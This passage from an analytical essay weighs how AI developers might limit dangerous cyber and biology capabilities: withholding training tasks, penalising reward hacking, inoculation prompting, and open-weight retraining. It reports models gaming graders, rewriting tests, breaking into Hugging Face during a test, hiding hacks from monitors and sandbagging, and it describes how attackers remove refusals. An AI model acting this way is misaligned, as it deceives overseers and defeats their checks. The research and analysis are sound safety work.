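It isn't clear which of these two conditions changed. Anthropic said in its summary of Opus 5's cyber results that it had not specifically trained the model for such tasks, but its summary for Opus 5.5 has no such statement. If Anthropic still left hacking exercises out of training, general progress made up for their absence within two months. If it began to include them, Opus 5.5's results may show how much they add.

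Results from a test of multi-stage attacks show how much depends on the type of model. Help Net Security, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), gives them for three models of the 5.5 generation. The description of the test matches CyScenarioBench, so the table sets them beside the earlier scores, though the two sets of challenges may not be identical:

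| Type of model | Generation 5 | Generation 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku (cheapest and fastest) | – | 3.3% |
| Sonnet | 3.3% | 46.1% |
| Opus | 33.7% | 67.6% |

Within each generation, the more expensive models did much better, which supports the view that size matters. But Sonnet rose from 3.3% to 46.1% in one generation, nearly matching Mythos 5's 47.0%. A developer who keeps cyber capability low by selling smaller models therefore can't assume it will stay low.

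A model that is better at programming isn't always better at cyberattacks. Sonnet 5.5 beat Anthropic's flagship, Opus 5.5, on a test of agentic coding but scored more than 20 points lower on the multi-stage attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*). If all cyber skill came from coding skill, the two models' attack scores should have been closer. Either hacking needs something that this coding test misses, such as keeping track of a long plan, or the models had different amounts of security practice.

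### What withholding gained Anthropic

Opus 5 needed nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, even though its exploits were weaker. Anthropic uses a small detector to screen the model's internal activity in every conversation, and a separate classifier decides whether to block what the detector flags. The main difference is that Opus 5 may search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps people fix their own programs. It may not search compiled programs, where attackers without the source code usually have to look.

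Lower capability may have made this concession easier, but it wasn't essential, since Fable 5.1 has the same permission and shares its parameters with the more capable Mythos 5.1. The clearer benefit is fewer interruptions. According to thezvi, the classifiers for Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those for Fable 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. When a model can do less harm, its developer can let more borderline requests through. thezvi suspects that Anthropic also improved the classifiers, so leaving cyber tasks out of training may explain only part of the reduction.

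Anthropic limits what users get more dependably by answering risky requests with an older model. Fable 5.1 usually routes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers consistently flagged the cyber tests, so Fable 5.1's performance on them is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 also routes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Opus 4.8 wrote two full exploits in 410 runs, so it gives an attacker little help, however the newer models were trained. This protection works only while the developer controls access and the classifier flags the request.

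Leaving cyber tasks out of reinforcement learning seems to have done little harm to Opus 5's general ability, since it matched the more expensive Fable 5 on many tests and set new records on some. The omission mainly hurt security professionals, who need exploits to show that a flaw is serious and to test their own defences. Anthropic exempts verified professionals from some of the blocks, but this doesn't help when the model lacks the skill they need.

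### Models trained for security work

By contrast, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. The model also differed from its predecessors in other ways, so this alone doesn't show how much such training adds.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on separate expert-level security tasks. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on security tasks and Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on them, then models with and without targeted training reached about the same level within a short time of each other. AISI regards the skills it first saw in Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

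However, similar performance by two companies' models is weak evidence about the effect of security training, because GPT-5.5 might have been much worse without it and Mythos Preview much better with it. Epoch AI, which reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models, also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. If targeted training improves only one of them, a single overall score could hide its effect.

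### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To measure what withholding achieves, a developer would have to start several RL runs from the same base model and change only the tasks. This removes size and pretraining data as explanations. Four runs would cover the main possibilities:

- ordinary coding tasks, as the developer would normally collect them
- the same tasks after removing every one that resembles security work
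- ordinary coding tasks plus hacking exercises
- mathematics and writing tasks only, with no coding

All four runs should use the same amount of computation. Otherwise the run with hacking exercises would get more practice overall, and some of its advantage would come from that. The developer would then test each model on finding flaws, writing exploits and carrying out multi-stage attacks, using private tasks that no corpus could contain. The tests should cover many different flaws rather than repeat a few, since repeated attempts at one flaw add little information.

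The result that matters most is the share of the total gain that ordinary coding produces by itself:

*T = (S_coding − S_base) / (S_both − S_base)*

Here *S_base* is the base model's score, *S_coding* is the score after ordinary coding tasks, and *S_both* is the score after coding tasks and hacking exercises. If the scores are 5%, 40% and 60%, *T* is about 64%, so leaving out the exercises prevents only about a third of the gain. The Claude results suggest that *T* would be high for finding flaws and lower for writing exploits, but *T* can't be calculated from them.

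The experiment would have a moderate cost for a company that already trains such models, since each run repeats only the RL stage. A developer could also start with a smaller model, although small models may fail at exploits regardless of how they are trained. Haiku 5.5 wrote a full exploit in only four of 410 ExploitBench runs, so an experiment on a similar model would need easier tasks to detect any difference.

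Repeating the four runs on a base model pretrained without security texts would test filtering the pretraining data and withholding hacking exercises together. If the exercises helped that model much less, filtering would make withholding more effective, because the model would have less knowledge to build on when it practiced. If they helped just as much, a developer could keep the security texts and preserve the model's ability to write safe code.

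The comparison between the first two runs would be the most useful in practice. If removing tasks that resemble security work lowered the scores a lot, developers could keep cyber capability down by sorting their coding tasks more carefully. If it made no difference, they would have to train less on programming, which few companies would accept.

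## Is it better to penalise a hazardous action or to leave the task out?

Including or leaving out whole tasks is an imprecise way to control what a model learns, because the same coding task can produce both honest and hazardous attempts. A model asked to fix a bug may fix it, or it may break into the grading system and make it report a pass. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions a serious case in which agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Reward hacking is one suggested explanation.

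A developer can reward success regardless of how the model achieved it, penalise the hazardous action, remove attempts that include the action from training, or remove the whole task. Penalising the action is the better way to reduce a model's inclination to take it. Leaving the task out makes more sense if the developer is more worried about the skill itself, though the model may still learn the skill elsewhere.

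### Four attempts at one task

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding task. Attempt A fixes the bug honestly, B breaks into the grading system, and C and D fail. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The penalty for breaking in is 2, which leaves B with a reward of −1. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average of the attempts that count:

| Choice | Average reward | A | B | C | D |
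|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward any success | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penalise the break-in | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop attempt B | 0.33 | +0.67 | no signal | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Drop the task | – | no signal | no signal | no signal | no signal |

If any success counts, the model also gets better at breaking in, because the update strengthens every step that led to B's success.

The penalty makes break-ins less likely and doubles the push towards the honest fix. Its effect on the model's skill at breaking in is less obvious. This kind of RL applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt. If A and B begin with the same words, working out how the tests run, those words are pushed up by 1 and down by 1, and the two cancel out. Training then changes only what follows, which in B is the decision to attack the grader and the attack itself. Once the model stops choosing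 the attack, attempts like B no longer occur and there is nothing left to penalise, so the model may still know how to break in.

Dropping break-in attempts from training gives no direct signal about them, but their probability can still change because the probabilities of all behaviours must add up to one. Suppose the model breaks in 25% of the time, succeeds honestly 25% of the time and fails 50% of the time. An update multiplies the weight of honest success by 1.07 and divides the weight of failure by 1.07. After rescaling, the probability of a break-in rises from 25% to about 25.4%, because some of the probability lost by failure goes to break-ins. Once honest successes outnumber failures, the same kind of update makes break-ins rarer. The numbers would differ in a real model, where the behaviours also share parameters. Still, the calculation suggests that dropping attempts is riskiest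 on hard tasks.

Leaving out the whole task doesn't change how likely the model is to break in or to fix the bug honestly, except through training on other tasks. The model also misses useful practice in fixing bugs.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty works only if honest work pays better on average than cheating. Suppose a break-in always fools the grader, a detector catches a fraction *d* of break-ins without flagging honest work, and the penalty is *λ*. A break-in then earns 1 − *dλ* on average, and an honest attempt earns its success rate *p*. Honest work pays better if

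*λ > (1 − p)/d*

If the model honestly solves 35% of the tasks and the detector catches 90% of break-ins, a penalty of about 0.72 is enough. If the model solves only 5% and the detector catches 30%, the penalty has to exceed 3.

A penalty that is too small can reinforce the break-in. Suppose a break-in still earns 0.25 after the deduction, and the other three attempts in the group fail, earning 0. The average reward is then about 0.06, which gives the break-in an advantage of about +0.19, so training makes it more likely.

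The developer of Beam chose a middle course for coding tasks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, another model examined submissions that passed the tests, and those it judged to be successful hacks received a reward of zero. In the example, B would then count as an ordinary failure, giving A an advantage of +0.75 and the other three −0.25 each. This never rewards a detected break-in, but discourages it no more than an honest failure.

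Beam's developer also graded submissions in a separate environment, so that a model couldn't carry changes from its own workspace into the grader. Blocking an action this way needs no detector and gives the model no practice at it. This works for attacks on the grader, but not for hacking exercises, because the model has to carry out an attack to complete the task.

### Experiments with penalties

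In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which cheating is easy to measure. It uses the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, with one file for the answer and one for the test. A model can pass by finding a valid calculation, or it can cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test. The researchers can check the arithmetic, so they always know whether a passing answer is valid.

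Only two of the eight models that went straight into RL learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. After this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, cheated in 96% of its final answers.

Khalifa and colleagues used this model to compare ways to reduce cheating. Penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 kept cheating below 20%, and the model continued to solve more problems honestly. Cheating still received a higher reward than failing, so the penalties probably worked because the model could solve many of the problems honestly. Adding a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also kept cheating below 20%, but the rate of honest solutions fell to zero.

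Removing the cheating examples, of which there were fewer than 200, before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout RL, and honest success reached about 78%. When an unwanted behaviour comes from the training examples, filtering them can therefore work better than correcting the behaviour later through rewards. However, two of the eight models discovered cheating without any such examples, so filtering is not a complete solution.

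The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks where the model had not been penalised. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the model cheated in 3% of its passing solutions before fine-tuning and RL, and in 38% afterwards. With larger penalties during RL, the share after training was 15%, still five times the original rate.

The penalties in this experiment relied on a nearly perfect detector, because every cheat changed a file and simply comparing the files revealed it. Wong and colleagues tested less reliable detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. Without any safeguard, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

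Wong and colleagues penalised attempts flagged by another language model or by a small classifier that examined the trained model's internal state, but most runs still ended in hacking. Penalties based on a monitor can teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up, which may explain why simulated detectors with purely random errors worked as well or better. Weak penalties did not stop the hacking at all. With the strongest penalties, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

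### Experiments with dropping attempts and tasks

Dropping flagged attempts was not a reliable alternative. When Wong and colleagues used the small classifier to choose which attempts to drop, the model no longer learned to change its internal state to fool the classifier, but it still learned hacks that the classifier missed. With another language model as the detector, dropping attempts brought no benefit. A hack that the detector misses still earns its full reward, and dropping the others does nothing to discourage them. Hard problems may have made this worse, because the model initially solved only about 20% of them, so failures far outnumbered honest successes, as in the calculation above. Dropping also leaves related behaviour in place. For instance, an attempt that solves the problem but also replaces the test function counts as an honest success, so training reinforces all of it.

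Making the problems easier reduced reward hacking. Without a safeguard, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking on a problem set of which the model initially solved 49%, compared with 100% on the hard set. This is consistent with the inequality for *λ*, since a model that succeeds honestly more often has less to gain from cheating.

A developer can also drop the tasks that are most likely to lead to hacking. *SimHack* (2026) used records of 325 RL runs on programming problems to build a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin. Using the simulator to order tasks and identify risky prompts delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6%. A delay is useful if training ends before hacking begins, but it doesn't show that the model would never learn to hack. Hacking began sooner when the model made more attempts per prompt, probably because it had more opportunities to find a first successful hack by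 chance.

Some methods change neither the tasks nor their rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* added a separate penalty during training that keeps the model's next-token predictions for the prompt close to those of the original model but lets its answers change. Hacking rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. The method needs no hacking detector, so it would be valuable if it also worked in larger models.

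Most of these experiments used small models and hacks that take little skill, such as writing a test that always passes. They measure whether a model cheats when it can, and provide little evidence about whether a penalty would weaken a difficult skill like writing exploits.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models with similar ability to exploit tasks can differ widely in their inclination to do so. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the exploits in new kinds of tasks when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the tasks, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. A developer who tested only for unprompted cheating would wrongly conclude that Qwen was much less capable of it.

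### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions but not the reward. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and removes the request when people use the model. This is meant to teach the model to misbehave only when asked.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They added an instruction to write code that passes this test but fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code without making cheating its default.

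The instruction's wording matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with its later effect, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so the rule couldn't be used to choose between them.

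Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation during RL. It nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the inoculation instruction, but honest success fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties therefore preserved more of the useful skill. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also compared penalties with inoculation, using Qwen3-4B. With the best interventions, the model did about as well as one trained without the loophole.

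The drawback of inoculation for a dangerous skill is that it doesn't stop the model practising it. In the worked example, B still has an advantage of +0.5, so the model continues to practise breaking in, and inoculation should change only the circumstances in which it does so.

Several studies confirm that the behaviour remains available after inoculation. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default, but the bad behaviour was fairly easy to bring back by telling them "You are evil". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default without making it inaccessible.

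Sometimes the cue is much less obvious. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also trigger bad behaviour, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, as RL does, reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word to mark the unwanted behaviour in midtraining. Adding the word "quarantine" to a later prompt raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to 0.51.

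Inoculation therefore makes testing harder, since a model may do well only because the test prompts don't resemble the training prompts. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven experimental set-ups and warns that researchers can misread their results if they ignore this mismatch. The same problem occurs without inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a programming format, the rate rose to 25%.

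### Recovering a suppressed skill

An earlier paper, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), shows how easily further training can recover a capability that a model has but doesn't normally display. The researchers fine-tuned models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, to find out whether a developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities could miss a hidden one.

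For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries much less information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried RL, for cases where nobody can supply good demonstrations but someone can recognise a correct answer. RL recovered most of the hidden programming performance but did much worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never solved a problem, so there were few successes to reinforce. A few examples can therefore easily recover a suppressed skill that is hard to recover through rewards alone.

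Later work has recovered hidden capabilities without retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) changed a small part of each model's internal activity to match its state when it answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94–101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. An adjustment based on school science questions also brought out hidden answers on WMDP. Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations is still the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

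A penalised model, like a password-locked one, may have a skill it has learned not to use. But the comparison calls for caution, because Greenblatt and colleagues made most of their locked models by briefly fine-tuning finished ones, which may change them only superficially. In a toy experiment, models they had locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Reference-grafting worked similarly well on models that had learned through RL to underperform, which is closer to the effect of a penalty.

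### When to penalise and when to withhold

The better choice depends on whether the developer worries more about what the model will do unasked or about what people could get it to do.

Penalties are better suited to preventing break-ins that nobody asked for. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, some of the avoidance carried over to other tasks. A model that never trains on tasks where it could cheat doesn't learn this avoidance, and it may discover cheating when it first has the chance. But a penalty only works on actions the model takes during training. A break-in that the model attempts once in 100,000 tries will hardly ever appear there, so the developer can't rely on penalties to prevent rare but serious actions.

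Penalising makes little sense when an attack is the only way to complete a task. A hacking exercise has no honest attempt like A. If every successful attack earns −1 and every failure earns 0, the model learns to fail on purpose, much like a password-locked model without its password. The penalty also has no effect unless the model can already attack. Leaving the exercise out avoids this practice, but a model can still become much better at attacking software without deliberate training on such exercises, as Claude Opus 5 did.

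Most of what a model learns from ordinary coding tasks is useful, and dropping every task in which it might attack the grader would lose that training. A developer can instead keep these tasks, isolate the grader, and penalise any break-ins that still happen. Doing this while leaving out hacking exercises is probably better than only penalising hazardous actions or only leaving tasks out.

This still requires a detector that can tell a break-in from honest work. In a real repository, reading a configuration file that contains a password might be part of an attack or a normal step in debugging. If the detector wrongly flags the honest attempt A and the developer drops it, the model loses one good example. With a penalty of 2, A would earn −1, less than the attempts that failed, and training would discourage the honest fix. A developer whose detector often flags honest work may do better to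 drop the flagged attempts, even though this does less to discourage real break-ins.

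## Can someone who has the weights undo either choice?

A developer's filters, penalties and omissions take effect during training, but anyone who has the weights can continue that training. They can fine-tune the model on any text or train it in their own RL environments. To reward behaviour the developer penalised, or train skills the developer left out, they need tasks, a verifier and computing power. Rewards don't restore the filtered texts, so undoing a filter also requires a source for the missing facts.

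Li and Liu's formula makes the difference precise. If the developer trains a base model *p₀* with reward *R₁*, and someone else then trains the result with reward *R₂* and the same drift penalty *β*, the final probability of an answer is

*q₂(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp((R₁(x,y) + R₂(x,y))/β) / Z₂(x)*

The new trainer's reward adds to the developer's. If the developer deducted two points for a hazardous action and the new trainer awards two points for it, the two cancel, and the action becomes as likely as it was in the base model. Neither reward changes *p₀*, the action's probability in the base model, so a filter that lowered *p₀* still makes the action less likely.

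Cancelling a strong penalty is harder in practice, because RL can only reward actions the model takes. If *β* is 0.1, a penalty of two points multiplies an action's probability by e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. A new trainer would almost never see the action without first supplying a few demonstrations, though Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one to unlock a hidden skill. Withholding a task from training doesn't provide this protection, because the developer gave the task no reward to cancel.

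Outsiders already run RL on published models, as Wong and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments on reward hacking. Such experiments show that outsiders can change a small model's behavior, but they don't show how much dangerous skill outsiders could add to a large one.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a well-funded attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. This was unusual. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thezvi complains that Meta and DeepSeek don't visibly ask this question before they publish weights.

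*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes both the filtering and the attack. OpenAI had reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

The researchers then took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills, good RL software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective RL methods, first rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from a mixture of public, internal and synthetic datasets. In a separate run, they trained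 it on hacking exercises.

The biology training improved scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The table compares the result with human experts and with OpenAI's closed-weight model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
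|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | about 20% | above | worse |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | below | one point better |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | below | worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | below | worse |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with browsing. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI adds that SecureBio found the model less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss.

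Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to test whether reducing the biology data had helped. o4-mini is a closed-weight model with similar scores in general science and mathematics, but OpenAI had not reduced its biology data in the same way. Once the researchers had removed refusals from both models, the two also scored similarly in biology. The researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

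That conclusion is about a very mild form of filtering. If OpenAI dropped documents at random with a probability of one half, a fact that appeared in five documents would disappear from the data only about 3% of the time. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the weapons filter, because o4-mini may have had the same one. A fair test would need two models that differed only in their training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

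### More practice at hacking

The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which a player breaks into a program or cracks a cipher to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the model did slightly better than before, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any scenario without hints.

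Unlike in biology, the model had no refusals to remove, and the browser hardly helped. In 74% of attempts the model didn't try to use it, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking exercises added little.

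This result offers limited reassurance to a developer who wants to withhold hacking exercises, because if adding them after broad training barely changes the model, leaving them out barely protects anyone. It's also possible that 264 challenges were too few, or that the model was too weak to learn from them, and that a stronger model would benefit more. The study can't show which explanation is right. The gap that remained between Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that something beyond general training matters for finishing exploits, though it may not be practice.

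An attacker can also use an unchanged model and just try more often. Wallace and colleagues fitted the success rate on professional challenges with

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. The exponent *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *α* is 1, attempts are independent. If it were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

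### Was this really the worst case?

OpenAI used its best RL methods, but Wallace and colleagues admit they may not have reached the model's limits. Their datasets were small, their agent software was simple, and the hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown flaws.

The researchers never trained the model on the documents the filter had removed, which is the most important omission for judging the filter. They suggest at one point that more biology texts may not help an attacker much in the short term, because reducing the data had made so little difference. But in their list of limitations, they say that restoring the filtered documents could improve the model beyond what RL achieved, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The second view fits the theory better, so a worst-case test of a filtered model should let the attacker train it on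 the removed documents.

METR (2025) reviewed the study's methods and made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do in 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent, such as adding training data on faulty laboratory protocols. It only partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for calling a model "High".

Without those criteria, a comparison with o3 is hard to interpret. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for calling a model safe enough therefore depended on that one test, which involves finding errors in protocols. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. The new TroubleshootingBench strengthens the case somewhat, because both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss also scored below experts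 on it.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models but retrained only gpt-oss. An attacker could also retrain DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi models, so those models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested. This supports the paper's claim that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, but it doesn't make gpt-oss itself any safer.

OpenAI's scenario also left out attackers with more resources and people who cause harm by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights, which anyone could download for free. Many open-weight models already have public versions without refusals, so people who misuse a model don't necessarily have to pay to retrain it themselves.

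### What $36 can buy

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested the opposite extreme: a hypothetical attacker with eight hours on one data-centre GPU, costing less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, running in existing software for hacking agents. They tested it on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students.

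At first, the agent solved 58% of the tasks in a single attempt. The best use of the eight GPU-hours raised that rate by more than 40%, to more than 81%, or about eight more tasks. The most effective method needed no training and let the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure.

Part of this 40% gain, which cost $36, comes from giving the agent more attempts, so it doesn't measure improvement in the model's skill alone. The baseline allowed one attempt per task, while the improved result allowed several. If every task had a 58% chance of success and attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the score to 82%. Repetition helps less than that in practice because tasks differ in difficulty, and rewriting the instructions did work better than just trying again.

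Wei and colleagues also tried a simple method related to RL, fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts. This reinforces success but doesn't teach the model from its failures. After five passes through these attempts, the model did better on new tasks, whether it had one try or several. After ten passes, its attempts became less varied, and its chance of solving a task within many tries fell. Yue and colleagues had found a similar loss of variety after RL in mathematics. Wei and colleagues mention full RL as a more sophisticated option for an attacker but did not test it.

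Training matters more when the attacker gets only one try. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a downloaded program, from targets that change after a failed attempt, such as a login page that locks the account. An attacker can easily make many attempts on a program on their own computer, which can make up for an unreliable model, but a model attacking the login page needs practice beforehand to become reliable. With eight GPU-hours of compute, though, training was not the best use of it, because collecting examples and testing the trained versions used up too much.

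The $36 and OpenAI's budget of millions paid for different things. Wei and colleagues started with an older model and easy tasks, which left a lot of room for improvement, while OpenAI started with a model that had already been through extensive RL and tested it on professional tasks. An attacker can probably improve almost any model cheaply if its developer hasn't trained it thoroughly. The cost of giving a model expert skill that its developer withheld is still unknown.

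### Missing facts and missing practice

Someone who has the weights of a model that lacks practice at hacking can easily find material to train it on. Hacking competitions publish their challenges, and each one comes with an answer that a program can check. Wei and colleagues argue that results in cybersecurity are typically this easy to check, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked. Attacks can also make money, which can pay for more compute.

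Biology has no such convenient verifier, because practice there needs experts or real experiments. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. So an attacker with compute but not the expertise can't simply repeat OpenAI's training.

To restore missing facts, an attacker needs either a corpus or a search tool. Fine-tuning attacks by O'Brien and colleagues showed that a corpus can be enough to partly restore them at modest cost. Recovery is even easier for models of biological sequences, because the missing data is mostly public. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that some harmful knowledge may also persist inside a filtered model. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, concludes that filtering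 these models slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. GovAI also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards. An attacker may therefore no longer need to be a machine-learning engineer to retrain a model.

Someone who has the weights can also give the model a search tool instead of retraining it on the missing texts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, lists online retrieval among the ways a model can regain a capability that its developer kept out of training. For gpt-oss, access to a browser and the removal of refusals accounted for most of the improvement in biology. However, a search tool can find only information that is available online.

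These differences favour filtering in biology and make withholding training tasks a weak protection against cyber offence, at least for open-weight models. If a developer both filtered biology texts and withheld biology tasks, an attacker would have to find the right texts and a way to grade the model's practice.

### Reinforcement learning on a filtered model

The obvious experiment is to train a filtered model and its unfiltered twin with the same RL and compare them, but no published study seems to have done this for a dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* compared such twins but used no RL, and Roland and colleagues also stopped before RL. *DETER* tests fine-tuning too, measuring how much text an attacker with a well-chosen learning rate needs for the filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered one. The gpt-oss study ran RL on a model pretrained on filtered data but had no unfiltered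 twin.

If RL only elicits abilities a model already has, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models should grow during training. Suppose the unfiltered model solves a hazardous task in 2% of attempts and the filtered one in 0.01%. In groups of 64 attempts, about 73% of the unfiltered model's groups contain a success, but only 0.6% of the filtered model's do. The filtered model would need more than 100 times as much computation to get its first few successes to learn from. Meanwhile, the unfiltered model would become reliable. Both models' scores when allowed a very large number of attempts should stay roughly the same.

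If RL creates capabilities, the gap should shrink on tasks that need several steps. The filtered model still has its general biology knowledge and reasoning habits, and RL could teach it to combine them into solutions it had never produced. Its success rate should then rise even at the largest number of attempts, as it did for some of Qu's models.

Under both views, a pass-or-fail reward won't teach the filtered model facts that it can't deduce, and a browser should narrow the gap, since both twins can then read the same pages. The experiment would therefore be most informative without a browser, on troubleshooting tasks that require planning as well as facts. Questions like those in WMDP-Bio would mostly test recall and couldn't show which view is right.

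The gpt-oss results are consistent both with RL creating new capabilities and with RL only eliciting existing ones. Most of the improvement in biology came from compliance and browsing, as expected if RL only elicits existing capabilities. But the model had already been through so much RL that another round would have added little even if RL can create new ones.

Researchers could run the comparison on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, which come in filtered and unfiltered versions. But these models have 6.9 billion parameters and weak general abilities, so both versions might fail at troubleshooting. If both failed, researchers would learn nothing about filtering, so they would first have to find tasks that the unfiltered model solves at least occasionally.

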